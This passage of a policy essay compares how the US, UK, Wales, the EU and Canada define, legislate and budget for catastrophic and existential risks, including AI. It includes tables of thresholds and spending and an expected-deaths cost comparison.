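|---|---|---|
| California's "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 (or serious injuries) | 160 million |
| New York's first version | 100 (or serious injuries) | 80 million |
| Top category in the British register | More than 1,000 | 8 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's global catastrophe | 10 million | 800 |
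| Stauffer and colleagues' global catastrophic risk | 10% of humanity | 10 |
| Shulman and Thornley's global catastrophe | 5 billion | 1.6 |

The last column is based on a population of 8 billion and excludes anyone who might have lived later. The gap in money is smaller but still large, since California's $1 billion is one ten-thousandth of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion.

Legislators may also have had larger disasters in mind when they set a low threshold. California's law covers any AI system that could kill everyone, because such a system could also kill 50 people. Regulators also need a definition they can apply to real incidents while there is still time to act. But a developer has the same duties under the law whether its model might kill 60 people or 6 billion, and the civil penalty for a violation is at most $1 million.

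There is a good case that the field influenced California's SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the law after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. One of the sponsors of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. SB 53 kept mostly the transparency requirements, which people can support for reasons other than extinction risk, such as worries about cyberattacks, fraud or the power of large companies.

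### Posterity without extinction, and the reverse

Wales has the best-known law to protect future generations. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and work towards seven goals, including a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a thriving Welsh language. A commissioner advises these bodies and reviews their progress.

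The commissioner sometimes takes part in large decisions. When the Welsh government was considering a motorway around Newport that would have cost over £1 billion, Sophie Howe, then commissioner, argued against it. The First Minister cancelled the road in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. So the law has some force, but none of its goals concerns human survival, and a Welsh health board could comply fully without discussing engineered pandemics.

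Policy Horizons Canada's *Global existential risks* (2023), a foresight paper that predicted a place for the subject at the UN summit, cites Bostrom and Ord and describes longtermism as the philosophical foundation for many people who worry about these risks. It accepts that advocates have made a strong case that the threats are real. It also reports the objection that neglecting present problems could weaken the institutions needed to deal with later ones, and it warns against "all-or-nothing thinking".

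The paper ends with the question of how governments should divide limited money and attention among threats that differ in probability and timing, and leaves it unanswered. It carries a disclaimer that its content may not represent the Canadian government's views. Canada's first National Risk Profile, published the same year, concentrated on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. Canadian officials had read the argument about extinction and could explain it well, but they had not used it to set their priorities.

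### What governments spend

Budgets give a rough idea of how much priority these risks receive. The figures below are rounded. The shares are of total public spending in the first two rows and of all central government spending in the last three.

| Programme | Yearly spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | £66 million | 0.005% |
| British biological security, including ordinary disease | £1.5 billion | 0.1% |
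| NASA's planetary defence | About $280 million | 0.004% |
| American AI institute, in its first budget | Up to $10 million | 0.00015% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10 million | 0.002% |

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has nearly 190 member countries and a budget of only about $2 million a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a regular budget of over €400 million. One reason for the difference is that the convention has no inspectors, as its members have never agreed on how to check compliance.

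The budgets in the table don't follow from any reasonable reading of Bostrom. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $40 billion a year, about 140 times what NASA spends on asteroids, and they argued that the benefits to a country's living citizens alone would justify the spending. The table is incomplete because governments also reduce catastrophic risk through diplomacy, hospitals and the security of their nuclear weapons. Some useful work is also cheap, and a team that tests AI models may find it harder to hire good engineers than to get more money.

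How the budgets are divided is more informative than their size. Suppose an asteroid impact with an annual probability of 1 in 10 million would kill all 340 million Americans.

- 340 million × 1/10,000,000 = 34 expected deaths a year.
- 34 × $7 million = $238 million a year.

That is close to what NASA spends, even though the calculation ignores foreigners and future generations. (It is generous in one way, since no programme could remove the whole risk, and cautious in another, since finding smaller asteroids is also worth something.)

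By the same method, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 0.005% a year, or over 16,000 expected American deaths, valued at around $116 billion. The American AI institute's starting budget was less than a ten-thousandth of that. Nobody knows how much of the risk a bigger budget would remove, and the 0.38% is far less reliable than the asteroid figure. But if officials were ranking these dangers by expected deaths, they would at least have spent more on reducing this uncertainty.

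Governments seem to spend most readily on hazards that scientists can measure and engineers can build something to address. That would explain the asteroid budget, and perhaps also why nuclear site inspections cost so much more than overseeing a ban on biological weapons, which are much easier to hide.

The final table applies the five kinds of evidence to each government. Wales has its own row because its law covers only Welsh public bodies.

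| Government | Wording | Analysis | Legal duty | Institution | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong: "existential risk" in federal law | Strong: RAND's study of six hazards, though without a total | Moderate: report, strategy and exercise, with no strategy published; state laws on AI | Moderate: FEMA and an AI institute, but no dedicated office | Weak: 0.004% on asteroids, far less on AI testing |
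| United Kingdom | Moderate: "extreme" and "catastrophic" risks | Moderate: 89 risks, over two or five years | Weak: general duties to plan for emergencies | Strong: AI Security Institute | Moderate: 0.1% on biological security, 0.005% on the AI institute |
| Wales | Strong on future generations, none on extinction | Weak: long-term trends, not catastrophes | Strong on future generations, none on extinction | Strong on future generations: a commissioner | Weak: a small office |
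| European Union | Moderate: "systemic risk" | Moderate: a code that names loss of control | Strong for AI developers | Strong for AI: the AI Office | Weak: part of the Commission's own budget |
| Canada | Strong, but only in a foresight paper | Weak: the main risk profile covers ordinary hazards | None specific to extinction | Moderate: an AI safety institute | Weak: 0.002% |
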